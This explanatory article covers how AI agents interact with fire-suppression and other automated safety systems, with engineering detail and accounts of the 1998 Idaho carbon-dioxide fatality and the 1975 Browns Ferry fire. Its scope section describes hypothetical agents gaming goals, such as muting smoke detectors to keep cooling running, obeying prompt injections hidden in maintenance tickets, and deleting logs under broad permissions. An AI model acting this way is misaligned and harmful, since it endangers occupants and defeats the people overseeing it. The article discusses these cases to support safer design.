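# AI control of physical safety equipment: fire suppression, other automated safety responses, and limits on what an AI may trigger

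## What is an automated safety response, and when does an AI exceed its scope?

An automated safety response is a physical action that a system takes by itself to prevent or limit harm. For example, a fire panel releases extinguishing gas, a smoke detector stops the ventilation, and a train brakes because another train is stopped ahead. Engineers have built these systems for decades, mostly with fixed and fairly simple logic. AI systems are now being installed in the same buildings and plants, often to do other work, which raises the question of what an AI may trigger or hold back, and what keeps it within those limits.

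Suppose a data centre's owner has put an AI agent in charge of cooling. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, which are functions it can call to read data or cause an effect. This agent reads temperatures and adjusts fans and chillers through the building management system, the software that supervises heating, ventilation, power, doors and alarms. The fire and power controls are on the same network. The owner never asked the agent to use those controls, but nothing stops it from doing so.

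The situation is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Siemens markets an AI engine that learns how air moves through a data centre and then controls the cooling autonomously. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists ventilation, fire, electrical supply and door access among the systems that a single building automation system may control. No documented case has turned up of an AI discharging a fire-suppression system outside its scope. People know about the danger from conventional automation, which provides the basic vocabulary and the failure rates, and from experiments with AI models and official guidance.

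### From sensor to actuator

A sensor measures something, such as temperature or smoke density. Logic compares the measurement with a limit. An actuator, such as a valve, relay, motor or door release, turns the resulting signal into a physical effect. In a factory, the logic often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators according to fixed rules. In a gas fire-suppression system, it runs in the release panel, the fire-alarm control unit that determines whether to discharge the gas and sends the signal. Operational technology (OT) is the general name for the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

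An automated safety response fails if any stage of it fails. The safety consultant Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, describes a pipeline with three pressure sensors, one logic unit and two shutdown valves. When the pressure reaches 48 bar, at least two sensors, the logic unit and at least one valve must all work to stop the flow.

The chain can fail in two ways. It can act when there is no hazard, which is a spurious actuation (process engineers say "spurious trip"), or it can fail to act when there is one, which is a failure on demand. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), by the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, points out that the two come to light very differently. People notice a broken wire at once if it shuts down the plant, but a jammed valve shows no sign of a fault until someone needs it.

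Safety equipment can actuate spuriously even when no part is broken. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* also counts false demands as a cause, such as when a working detector responds to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame.

### Why fewer false alarms can mean more missed fires

Suppose that the server room has two smoke detectors. If either one can release the gas, a dead detector does no harm, because the other still works, but now there are two devices that can each cause a false release. If both must agree, one faulty detector cannot empty the cylinders, but one dead detector is enough to keep them full during a fire. Engineers call such rules voting. Kenexis gives illustrative figures for industrial sensors (the paper prints the trip rates without a unit; per hour is the reading that fits the standard formulas):

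| Devices that must agree | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3.3% | 4.5 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.14% | 9.0 |
| 2 of 2 | 6.6% | 0.0029 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.43% | 0.0087 |

Lundteigen and Rausand state the general rule behind the table. If *k* out of *n* devices must agree, the system tolerates *n* − *k* dead devices and *k* − 1 devices that raise a false alarm. The two numbers always add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of detectors, a designer can raise one only by lowering the other. Raising both requires more detectors. Two out of three is popular because it tolerates one dead device or one false alarm.

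The table probably overstates how much voting reduces spurious trips. Ye gives the spurious trip rate for two out of two as 2(1 − β)²λ²·MDT + βλ, where λ is the spurious failure rate of one device, MDT is the mean time that a failed device stays out of service, and β is the share of failures that affect all the devices at once, such as those caused by dust in the room. The formula reproduces Kenexis' figures if β is zero and a repair takes about 72 hours. If β is a modest 5%, requiring two detectors to agree makes spurious trips about 20 times less frequent than with a single detector, whereas the table implies about 1,500 times.

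A safety system that acts too often can end up never acting, because of how people respond to it. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust, and that operators may then bypass the function or inhibit it (block, delay or switch it off), sometimes permanently. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function, but Ye finds that engineers often ignore this requirement.

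### When no default is harmless

The usual way to handle uncertainty is to put the system in a safe state, the condition it is meant to fall back to when something fails. Kenexis describes the common industrial design, in which the plant runs only while a circuit has power, so cutting the wire stops the plant. This works well wherever a stopped plant is harmless.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, calls a failure that needlessly triggers the safety function a "safe failure" because the equipment ends up in its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand object that a needless activation can itself create a hazard, as when an airbag inflates while the car is moving. Similarly, the automation consultant Béla Lipták warns in *The philosophy of fire alarms and safety* (2024), a trade-magazine question-and-answer column from Control Global, that if a full plant shutdown turns off the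 cooling, the result can be as bad as the original problem or worse.

Gas fire suppression has no default state that is always safe. Carbon dioxide kills people at the concentration needed to put out a fire, so a system that released it at every power cut would endanger anyone in the room. Holding the gas back would leave any fire unfought, which can also kill people. Whether either default is safe depends on whether there is a fire and whether anyone is inside, which is why gas systems use alarms, delays and manual controls.

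The engineers in the Control Global column disagree on who should decide in such cases. One would replace the automatic plant shutdown with a button that operators press once they are sure. Another wants people involved in the decision but admits that stress and fatigue impair people's judgment, including his own. Lipták trusts neither and wants a further layer that evaluates the consequences of an action and can overrule it, whether a person or a machine initiated it. These are practitioners' opinions, not findings, but Lipták's layer would at least have the advantage of treating an AI's command like anyone else's.

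### Keeping control and safety apart

Ordinary control runs all the time to keep a process near its target, while a safety function may sit idle for years and then act once. If both depend on the same sensor or computer, a single fault can push the process out of bounds and also disable the safety equipment meant to respond.

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only purpose is to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that engineers historically kept these systems physically and logically disconnected from everything else. Some newer products combine control and safety, partly so that the safety part can send information to the control part, but the safety part must still comply with IEC 61511.

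Such systems belong mainly to chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A data centre's fire panel is a different kind of equipment. Simon Lucchini, a safety-systems specialist who also answers in the Control Global column, explains that in North America and many other places, fire panels for occupied buildings count as life-safety equipment under building and fire codes, with their own certification, long battery backup and standard displays for firefighters. The panel is therefore independent in its own right. It stays independent if its connection to the building management system only sends alarm status out, but it may not if the connection also carries commands in, because a command might make the panel act.

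### Five roles for an AI

In joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. A finer division is useful for safety equipment.

| Role | In the data centre, the AI ... | Between the AI and the physical effect |
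|---|---|---|
| Detecting | classifies camera images as smoke or no smoke | the logic that receives the result |
| Advising | recommends that staff cut power to a hot rack | a person |
| Requesting | proposes a gas release to the fire panel | a check that can refuse |
| Commanding | opens the circuit breaker | nothing |
| Inhibiting | mutes a smoke detector during building work | nothing, and no effect shows until there is a fire |

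An AI's role depends on what its output triggers. If a smoke classifier's output alone releases the gas, that output works as a command, even if the maker sells the classifier as a detector. When fires are rare, even a very accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones. In a hypothetical room that has one fire in a hundred years, an AI that checks one image a minute and errs once in ten million images would make about 53 million checks over the century and raise about five false alarms for the single true one. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones.

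An AI that only advises can also end up effectively making the decisions if staff come to approve whatever it recommends. The agencies warn about this overreliance and say that large language models, the text-trained models inside most current AI agents, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. Their concern is reliability, since these models tend to produce plausible falsehoods.

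The ability to inhibit safety equipment tends to get less suspicion than it should. An agent that can mute detectors can cause a failure on demand that stays hidden, even if the agent looks harmless because it can't trigger anything.

### Scope, authority and four ways past the line

An AI system's scope is what someone has authorised it to do, with which equipment and under what conditions. Its authority is what it can technically make equipment do, regardless of its instructions. The cooling agent's scope covers fans and chillers, perhaps only within a certain temperature range and never while smoke extraction is running. Its authority covers every control on the network that accepts its commands.

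Authority is often wider because wide access is convenient to install. Noda, which sells AI agents for buildings, describes a device that plugs into an existing building management network and gives read and write access to whichever supported protocols the site uses, with no reprogramming. Whether that access includes the fire panel depends on what the site has connected and what the installer has blocked.

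An AI agent exceeds its scope when it acts on equipment, or under conditions, that its authorisation does not cover. If it sets a chiller badly and the servers overheat, it has done its job poorly but stayed within its scope. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes how AI agents in general can exceed their scope. Its hypothetical scenarios concern computer systems, so the versions that follow adapt them to the data centre.

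*Error* is the most straightforward reason an agent exceeds its scope. The agent misreads an ambiguous instruction or acts on false information it generated itself. Buildings make such errors more likely because, as Noda observes, the same name for a sensor or switch can mean different things in different buildings. An agent could mistake "purge" for a ventilation setting and start the smoke extraction.

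An agent can also pursue *a permitted goal by unintended means*, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies imagine an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, the cooling agent could meet its target for uninterrupted cooling by muting the smoke detectors, because a smoke alarm stops the fans.

*Manipulation by an outsider* can happen even when the agent's goal is sound. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as a maintenance ticket, and the agent carries them out. In the related "confused deputy" pattern, a person with few access rights gets a trusted agent to do something that person could not do directly.

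Another problem is *permissions granted too broadly*. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenario, an organisation gives a software-update agent write access across the file system, and a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs without malfunctioning, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. Permissions also become outdated, because organisations may review them only when they first deploy an agent, and software may keep relying on an old "allow" decision.

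Error, gaming and manipulation explain why an agent attempts something outside its scope, while broad permissions explain why the attempt can reach the gas valve. Better training might make such attempts rarer, and least privilege limits what they can affect. Under least privilege, a component gets only the authority its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A cooling agent that can write only to fans and chillers may still misread a label or obey a forged ticket, but it cannot open the gas valve. It can still set off the fire panel without sending it a command, by letting a rack overheat until it smokes.

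## How does a gas fire-suppression system decide to discharge?

Computer rooms with gas protection usually have a total-flooding system, which fills the entire room with gas instead of aiming it at one object. When a rack in the data centre overheats and begins to smoke, the system's release panel goes through a fixed sequence of detecting, warning, waiting and switching equipment off before it releases the gas. No AI takes part in this sequence. The evidence on how it works comes from standards, regulators' guidance and manufacturers' documents.

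In the US, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes the standards. NFPA 12 covers carbon dioxide and NFPA 2001 covers "clean agents", which are gases that leave no residue. The current edition of each is from 2025. In Europe, EN 12094-1 sets the requirements for the panels.

### From the first detector to the countdown

Installers commonly divide a room's smoke detectors between two circuits, or zones, and mix them so that neighbouring detectors belong to different zones. When a detector in one zone responds, the panel sounds an alarm and staff investigate, but no gas flows. The countdown to discharge begins only when the other zone also goes into alarm, so a single faulty detector can't trigger a release. Engineers call this cross-zoning, and it amounts to two-out-of-two voting between groups of detectors. On some panels the rule is set in software rather than wiring, so anyone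 who can reprogram the panel can change how much evidence is required for a release.

A distinct evacuation alarm then signals people to leave. *Fixed Extinguishing Systems*, a guide from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes the employer's duty to provide an alarm that goes off before the gas is released, stands out above the room's noise or light, and leaves employees enough time to get out.

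That time comes from a delay built into the panel, which EN 12094-1 allows to last up to 60 seconds, according to a panel manual from Zekuritt (2024). The fire keeps growing during the delay, so there are exceptions. NFPA (2024) widened the grounds for omitting the delay when it revised NFPA 2001 for the 2025 edition. The older text covered only fast-growing fires, such as those in flammable-liquid stores, but the committee reasoned that waiting could cause unacceptable damage to equipment elsewhere too. Where the delay is omitted, the new text requires a supervised lockout valve that blocks the gas whenever anyone is in the room.

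During the countdown, someone who knows that the alarm is false can extend the delay by pressing an abort switch, which EN 12094-1 calls an emergency hold device. The switch usually works only while someone keeps pressing it, and the countdown continues when they let go. A person who misjudges a real fire can therefore hold the gas back only as long as they are willing to stand there. An abort command that software could send from elsewhere would lack this safeguard.

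### The arithmetic of two zones

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each zone gives 0.5 false alarms a year and that each alarm lasts 10 minutes before someone resets it. Ten minutes is about 0.000019 of a year. If the zones are independent, the chance that zone B raises a false alarm during any one false alarm in zone A is 0.5 × 0.000019, and zone A has 0.5 of these a year. Zone B may equally well come first, which doubles the result:

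2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.000019 ≈ 0.0000095 coincidences a year

That would be one false release in about 105,000 years, which is not believable because dust, mist from a broken humidifier or exhaust fumes drawn in from outside can reach both zones at once. If 5% of false alarms have such a common cause, they produce 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 false releases a year, or one in 40 years.

Almost all the risk then comes from shared causes, so quicker resets hardly help. Even if staff left every false alarm standing for 60 hours over a weekend, independent false alarms would coincide only about once in 290 years. Putting a different kind of detector in the second zone, such as a heat detector or an AI-based camera, helps more. If that cut the shared portion to 1%, the rate would fall to one false release in 200 years.

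Requiring both zones also costs missed fires. If each zone detects 95% of fires in time (again an invented figure), the rules compare as follows:

| Release when ... | Fires that trigger a release | False releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| the only zone alarms | 95% | 0.5 |
| either of two zones alarms | 99.75% | about 1 |
| both zones alarm | 90.25% | 0.025 |

The 90% figure is correct only if the zones miss fires independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, perhaps because the cooling air carries smoke away from the whole ceiling, the true figure is between 90% and 95%.

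In nearly all the missed cases (9.5 of the 9.75 percentage points), one zone does go into alarm, so a person on site can still release the gas by hand. An unstaffed room lacks this backup. Automatic release requires both zones to be in alarm, so muting one entire zone disables it, even if every detector in the other zone still works.

### Closing the room and releasing the gas

The panel also has to prepare the room. Warren Forensics' *In Cahoots* describes how activating a total-flooding system in a computer room typically stops the ventilation, closes the dampers (flaps in the air ducts) and triggers the emergency power-off. Running fans would dilute the gas, and open ducts would let it escape. Live equipment could keep heating whatever had caught fire, or reignite it with an electric arc. The power cut is the most disruptive of these steps in a false alarm, because it stops every server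 in the room even if someone aborts the gas discharge in time.

NFPA (2023), in committee material on ships' systems for the 2025 edition, notes that gas systems have repeatedly failed to perform as intended because crews did not close all the openings. It therefore prefers that openings close automatically.

The cooling agent from the earlier example could undo this step without touching the fire panel, because it is allowed to control the fans. If it restarted them in response to a rising temperature, they would blow the gas out of the room. This is an inference from how total flooding works, not a recorded failure. To prevent it, the fire panel's shutdown of the fans must override any command from the cooling agent.

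Next the panel sends current to an actuator, usually a solenoid (an electromagnet that moves a pin), which opens the valve on the gas cylinders. OSHA requires the gas to reach its design concentration (the share of the room's atmosphere the designer specified to put out the fire) within 30 seconds, or within 10 seconds for halon, an older chemical agent.

Nobody can recover the gas once it has discharged, and the cylinders stay empty until someone refills or replaces them. National Research Council Canada, explaining the intent of a Canadian fire-code rule, points out that an accidental actuation can make a system unavailable in a real fire.

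OSHA tells employers to maintain the gas concentration after discharge until the fire is out or under control. For fires that smoulder deep inside solid material, NFPA (2019) clarified in revising NFPA 12 that the full design concentration must last until the material is too cool to reignite. The 2023 committee text for ships sets a minimum of 15 minutes. The fans, dampers and doors therefore have to stay as they are for much longer than the release signal, which may last only seconds.

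### How dangerous the gas is

If someone is still inside, the harm depends on the agent. Carbon dioxide is by far the worst. Its minimum design concentration for total flooding is 34%, which *Overview of Acute Health Effects*, an appendix to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report, calls lethal. That is twice the 17% above which the UK government's *Compendium of Chemical Hazards* lists convulsions, coma and death. Some fuels need up to 72%, according to Skaggs in *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*.

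Inert gases such as nitrogen and argon are not poisonous, but they put out fires by reducing the oxygen that people also need. Chemical clean agents such as HFC-227ea work mainly by absorbing heat. They work at much lower concentrations and leave most of the oxygen in place, but too much can disturb the heart's rhythm, and fire can break them down into toxic products.

The exposure limits below are examples that NFPA's committee gave in 2023. The oxygen levels are simple arithmetic from normal air.

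| Agent | Concentration | Longest permitted exposure | Main danger during discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 34% or more | none is safe | poisoning and lack of oxygen |
| Inert gas | up to 43% | 5 minutes | about 12% oxygen left |
| Inert gas | up to 52% | 3 minutes | about 10% oxygen left |
| HFC-227ea | up to 10.5% | 5 minutes | effects on the heart |
| HFC-227ea | 11% | 1.13 minutes | effects on the heart |

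For HFC-227ea, raising the concentration by half a percentage point cuts the permitted exposure time from five minutes to 68 seconds. The same cylinders produce that increase if new equipment reduces the room's free air by about 5%. Since May 2026, NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2026) has barred concentrations with limits under five minutes from normally occupied spaces, unless a study shows that people can get out within the shorter time and the responsible authority approves it.

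The restriction on carbon dioxide is older and stricter. The insurer AXA XL reports that NFPA 12 has prohibited new total-flooding systems in normally occupied enclosures since its 2005 edition, with exceptions that the committee thinks should be very rare. The table of contents of the 2025 edition, NFPA's *Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* (2024), still lists a section on such restrictions. However, a room that people enter only occasionally and briefly counts as normally unoccupied under the definitions reprinted in ORR Protection's *Fire Suppression Bulletin* (2019). An unstaffed server room could well fit that description, though the gas is just as dangerous to a technician who enters it twice a month.

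Existing carbon dioxide systems in occupied rooms may stay, but AXA XL says they must have lockout valves, pneumatic alarms and pneumatic time delays. Gas pressure drives the pneumatic alarms and delays, so neither depends on the panel working properly. If a faulty panel, or software with access to it, opens the cylinders without warning, the gas still sounds the alarm and has to pass through the delay before it reaches the room.

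### Pre-action sprinklers

Some owners protect computer rooms with water instead. Ordinary sprinkler pipes are always full of water, so if a knock breaks a sprinkler head, the equipment below gets soaked. A pre-action system keeps the water behind a valve and fills the pipes with air. It detects fire as a gas installation does, but each sprinkler head also stays shut until heat opens it. Parrish (2024) says the reasons for choosing such a system are low-temperature and high-value areas, in *Fire Alarm System Interface with Releasing Panels*, a training presentation for the US fire-alarm trade.

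Parrish distinguishes single from double interlocks. With a single interlock, detection alone opens the valve and fills the pipes, but water comes out only where a sprinkler head has opened. With a double interlock, the valve opens only after both detection and a drop in air pressure, which normally means a head has opened.

| Event | Single interlock | Double interlock |
|---|---|---|
| False detection | pipes fill, room stays dry | pipes stay empty |
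| Broken head, no detection | air escapes, room stays dry | air escapes, room stays dry |
| Real fire | water is waiting when the head opens | water must first travel through the pipes |
| Fire that the detectors miss | no water | no water |

The double interlock suits a freezer, where a false alarm could otherwise fill the pipes with water that would freeze. It adds less protection in a computer room, since a single interlock already keeps the room dry after either fault alone, and it delays the water in every real fire.

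A pre-action sprinkler system also limits the effect of a false command. A false release signal makes a gas system release gas into the room, but it only makes a single-interlock pre-action valve fill some pipes with water. Heat must still open a sprinkler head before the water is discharged, and software can't directly produce that heat.

### Supervision and manual release

A typical gas system needs power to discharge, unlike the industrial circuits that stop a plant when they lose power. A broken wire would therefore go unnoticed until a fire, so the panel supervises the circuit by passing a small current, too weak to move the pin, through the wiring and the solenoid. If the current stops, the panel shows a fault.

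An intact circuit does not prove that the gas can come out. Technicians remove actuators from the cylinders for maintenance, and the wiring can be intact while an actuator is detached from its valve. TLX Technologies' *Supervision for Releasing Devices on Extinguishing Systems* (2016) reports several cases in which technicians had fitted actuators wrongly or left them unattached. TLX has a commercial interest because it sells actuators with a built-in position switch, but the 2015 edition of NFPA 2001 added a requirement, effective from January 2016, that removing an electric actuator trigger a visible and audible warning at the panel.

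Even position switches do not test the rest of the discharge sequence. NFPA 12 therefore calls for a full discharge test of each installed system, which also checks the delays, alarms, dampers and power shutdown. According to the standard's explanatory annex, extra cost and interruption to business are not valid reasons for waiving the test.

Manual release covers fires that the detectors miss or that a person notices first. OSHA requires at least one manual station for each protected area, and recommends that the person using it first check, if possible, that the room is empty. On ships, the 2023 committee text requires two separate actions, such as breaking a glass and then pulling a handle, to prevent accidental or mischievous release. It also rules out automatic release in spaces larger than 170 cubic metres where a discharge could interfere with safe navigation. Many engines draw their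 air from the room they are in and must stop before the gas flows, and in a crowded shipping channel the ability to steer may matter more than putting the fire out at once. The crew has to decide which matters more, because smoke detectors don't detect nearby ships.

An interlock can also make manual release safer. In a bulletin on a vault protected by carbon dioxide, OSHA recommended that the pull station inside work only if the door is open when someone pulls the handle, and that the gas flow only after the door has closed. Someone inside the closed vault then cannot release the gas on themselves.

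### Disabling a release and isolating it

Before maintenance, staff need to be sure the gas will stay in its cylinders. They can set the panel not to release it, open a switch in the wiring to the actuator, or close and lock a valve in the gas pipe. These methods offer very different protection.

Disabling discharge in software is a poor defence against a fault in the computer that runs the software. At an Idaho laboratory in 1998, the panel's microprocessor generated false release signals when the mains power went off, according to Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation* (1999). *NFS2-640 Operations* (2019), the manual for another fire panel, forbids users of carbon dioxide systems to treat software disable functions as a lockout, and tells them to stay out of the room until a physical lockout is complete.

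A disconnect switch is better, because a false signal cannot cross an open circuit. Parrish lists one among the requirements for releasing systems. But the switch does not stop gas released by a leaking cylinder valve or by a person pulling the release lever on the cylinder. A closed lockout valve stops the gas in all three cases. The 2025 edition of NFPA 2001 covers disconnect switches and lockout in separate sections, according to the table of contents published by Standards.ie.

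The 1993 edition of NFPA 12 required a lockout but did not define one. The company that ran the Idaho laboratory argued that disconnecting the release heads from the cylinders satisfied this requirement. By 2024, NFPA's committee was describing a lockout valve as an NFPA 12 requirement when it added the same safeguard to NFPA 2001.

Physical isolation can leave a room unprotected if someone forgets to reopen the valve, so the lockout needs supervision. A switch on the valve reports its position, and the panel shows a warning while the valve is closed. This connection only has to carry information from the valve to the panel. An AI agent with write access to the panel could cancel a software disable while a technician was still in the room, but it could not reopen a padlocked, hand-operated valve.

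## What happens when a safety response acts at the wrong time?

In the fire and aircraft cases below, the equipment followed fixed logic or broke down, and none of it involved modern AI. The cases still show what can happen when any person or system has authority over an actuator. Only the last case, a driverless taxi, had machine learning in the system that went wrong.

### Idaho, 1998: a panel that released gas while disabled

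Building 648 at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory held the high-voltage circuit breakers for a group of test reactors. A carbon dioxide system protected the breakers, with 55 cylinders in a shed outside and nozzles in the ceiling. On 28 July 1998, thirteen people were in the building preparing to service the breakers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998) is the main account of what followed. The department appointed the board the next day.

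In earlier years, crews had cut power only to the section they were working on. This time the planners decided to cut all the power to reduce the risk of electrocution. This also meant that the fire panel would lose its mains supply and switch to batteries while people were in the room.

At the briefing that afternoon, an operator asked whether to remove the electric release heads from the gas cylinders. Someone assured him that disabling the panel would prevent a discharge from any cause. At 5:44 p.m. staff disabled the release circuits, but only in the panel's software.

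Shortly after six, operators began opening eight breakers, about ten seconds apart. Within seconds of the last one, and with no alarm, the workers heard a hiss and then a "woosh", and white fog hid everything. Most of them ran for the west door, which was open only because cables for temporary lights passed through it. Eight got out and five lost consciousness inside. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that the air there was 50% carbon dioxide and 10.5% oxygen.

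The power cut then delayed the rescue. The laboratory had moved its breathing apparatus out of the building in 1993, partly to save money, and kept it in a van at an emergency centre. That centre had also lost power, its backup generator could not start automatically, and the chain for opening the garage door by hand did not work. The van arrived 13 minutes after the discharge. By then rescuers without breathing equipment had brought out three people. To reach one of them, two rescuers took a deep breath and went about 15 feet into the building. Teams with apparatus removed the last two people at 6:33 p.m. One electrician died, and three other workers needed hospital treatment.

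#### The missing 25 seconds

A mechanical device in the pipework, which worked without the panel, did hold the gas back for about 25 seconds after the cylinders opened. The board therefore concluded that an earlier breaker, No. 13, had triggered the release, and that the gas reached the room as operators opened the last one. While gas built up behind the device, no alarm sounded and the crew kept working.

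The evacuation alarm did not sound because it was a step in the panel's normal discharge sequence, which the release skipped. The original 1971 drawings included pressure switches that would have sounded the alarm when gas entered the pipes, but the designers deleted them, and a 1997 upgrade did not restore them. Lockheed Martin Idaho Technologies, the contractor that ran the site, later argued that the fire code did not require the switches. That argument concerns compliance and doesn't affect the board's point that 25 seconds of warning would probably have let everyone escape.

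#### How the panel fired

The board first suspected a voltage spike from outside the panel, perhaps with wiring errors contributing. On 14 August investigators disconnected the gas and repeated the switching. The release heads fired on the first attempt, again with no alarm. According to the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Consolidated Response to Type A Investigation of CO2 Fatality* (1998), nothing happened when staff tried again on 1 September, opening the breakers in a different order. Because an intermittent fault is hard to find by inspection, the contractor and two independent laboratories repeatedly tested panels of the same model.

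They traced the fault to the panel's own circuits. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Identification of the Specific Mechanism* (1999) sets out the sequence:

1. When the mains supply failed, the panel took one to three seconds to connect its batteries.
2. In that gap, the supply to the microprocessor fell from 5 volts to about 3, well below its specified range.
3. The starved microprocessor put out random pulses. To switch on a release circuit, a chip had to receive two particular pulses at the same moment, and now and then the random ones coincided.
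4. The separate supply for the release heads was still above 20 volts, which was enough to open the cylinders.

In a test on the actual panel from Building 648, all this took about 0.36 seconds. The resulting release signal lasted an eighth of a second. The choice of battery charger turned out to matter a great deal:

| Test | Repetitions | False releases |
|---|---|---|
| Mains cut, external charger fitted or batteries disconnected | over 1,000 | over 30 |
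| Mains cut, internal charger and good batteries | over 600 | 0 |
| Power switched on and off with electrical noise, good batteries | over 12,000 | 0 |

The last row is the evidence against the board's theory of an outside spike. It comes from a contractor with an interest in blaming the panel. But an independent laboratory ran the tests, and the other laboratory also recorded the random pulses.

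Building 648 had the external charger because the site's safety standard required 60 hours of battery backup. That took large batteries, and the manufacturer required an external charger for batteries of that size. To fit the charger, the installer followed the manual and cut a link on the circuit board. Nobody had noticed that current leaking back through that link kept the microprocessor running during the switchover. The standard was meant to make the panel more dependable in a power cut, but it had led to the only arrangement in which a power cut could set off the panel.

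#### Why the software setting made no difference

The testers cut the power with the release circuits enabled in software and with them disabled, and found no discernible difference. The manufacturer wrote, in a reply that the U.S. Department of Energy printed, that "Disable does not physically open the circuit." The setting stopped the program from sending a release signal, but the random pulses did not come from the program.

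The panel's records were no more useful than its settings. Its log recorded no alarm, command or malfunction, and the lights on the manual release stations still indicated a normal system after the cylinders had emptied. An operator or an AI agent checking the panel remotely would have found nothing wrong. The laboratory and the department's Idaho office concluded that where safety depends on a device's state, designers should measure that state directly, for instance the position of a valve instead of the command sent to it.

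The system's record had also been misleading. It had lost mains power ten times in the 16 months before the accident without a discharge, according to the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Supplemental Response to the Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1999). If each power cut had a 3% chance of causing a release, roughly the rate in the tests, there was about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that ten cuts would cause none. A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once would have required almost 100 cuts. The real rate varied, since the fault was more frequent in a hot panel. Two approval bodies had also tested this model of panel without finding the defect.

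#### The argument about the lockout

A steam leak had accidentally set off the gas at the site in 1978, and a 1982 procedure required staff to isolate it physically. They did so in February and May 1998 but not in July. In interviews, the board learned that people considered a draft maintenance procedure too restrictive. The board concluded that physical isolation alone would have prevented the accident.

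The contractor replied that no regulation required a lockout for this job, because nobody was working on the gas system itself and the crew were familiar with it. The claim of familiarity is weak, because the board had found that the workers had no training in the hazard and variously described the evacuation alarm as a buzzer, a bell and a siren. The manufacturer maintained after the accident that the code did require a lockout and that its own software setting did not count as one. Each company was pointing to a real failure by the other, since either a sound panel or a closed valve would have kept the gas in.

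The contractor and the department's Idaho office both wrote that software-based disabling must not serve as a barrier between workers and a serious hazard. Designers therefore have to place whatever blocks a dangerous output downstream of the component that might produce it. An instruction telling an AI agent never to release the gas has the same weakness as the setting on the Idaho panel, because it sits inside the component that might fail.

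### Browns Ferry, 1975: a gas system that staff could not start

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks in the cable spreading room, where the control cables for two reactors run. They tested a seal with a candle flame, and at about 12:20 p.m. it set fire to the foam in the opening. The room had a fixed carbon dioxide system, but staff could not start it at first because someone had cut its power to protect the people working there.

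The precaution was reasonable, since discharges of such systems caused 63 deaths and 89 injuries between 1975 and 1998, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, which cited a draft from the Environmental Protection Agency. But with the gas unavailable, the workers beat the fire with a flashlight, stuffed rags into the hole and emptied portable extinguishers at it, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The shift engineer heard of a fire only at 12:34. Staff later got the fixed system working and discharged it by hand three times.

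It is hard to tell how much damage the delay caused. A draft was pulling the flames through the opening in the wall into the reactor building, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that the workers apparently did not realise this until the fire had damaged important control cables. In the spreading room, the fire never reached more than a few feet from the opening. Releasing gas there immediately might have put the fire out before it spread, but once the fire was in the reactor building, gas in the spreading room could have done little to stop it.

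Plant staff also held back water, even after the town's fire brigade arrived at 1:45 p.m., because they considered it too risky near the cables. NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) traces this fear to the regulators of the time, who had encouraged the use of gas in electrical areas because they expected water to cause short circuits and disable the backup safety systems. David Notley, the agency's first fire-safety expert, thought that using water early would have greatly shortened the fire and reduced the damage. If he was right, the ban on water did more harm than the missing gas. According to a contents list published by the NRC, the changes planned after the fire still included an automatic carbon dioxide system for the cable spreading rooms, along with pre-action sprinklers elsewhere.

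It is hard to predict which way a gas system will fail when it loses power. A power loss kept the gas from discharging during a fire in Alabama but released it in Idaho when there was no fire. The Alabama case also shows the risk of physically isolating a system for maintenance, since maintenance work is a common cause of fire.

The lesson from Browns Ferry is that taking a safety response out of service should include a way to restore it quickly. The people in the room need to know that the fire-suppression gas is off, someone outside must be able to restore it as soon as they have left, and a substitute such as a charged hose should be at hand in the meantime. An AI agent that schedules maintenance could help keep track of this, but it should not restore the gas itself, because it may not know whether everyone has left.

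### When one safety response sets off another

The Browns Ferry fire also set off safety equipment that made the operators' work harder. They shut down the reactor at 12:51 p.m. and three minutes later began losing the electrical boards that supplied the cooling systems. At 1:00 p.m. the main steam isolation valves closed automatically, sealing the reactor off from the turbine hall, which is sensible in many emergencies. NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* records that the closure here kept the reactor's steam from reaching the condenser to be cooled and cut off the steam that drove the feedwater pump. The operators had to lower the pressure through relief valves and find another way to supply cooling water, which they did.

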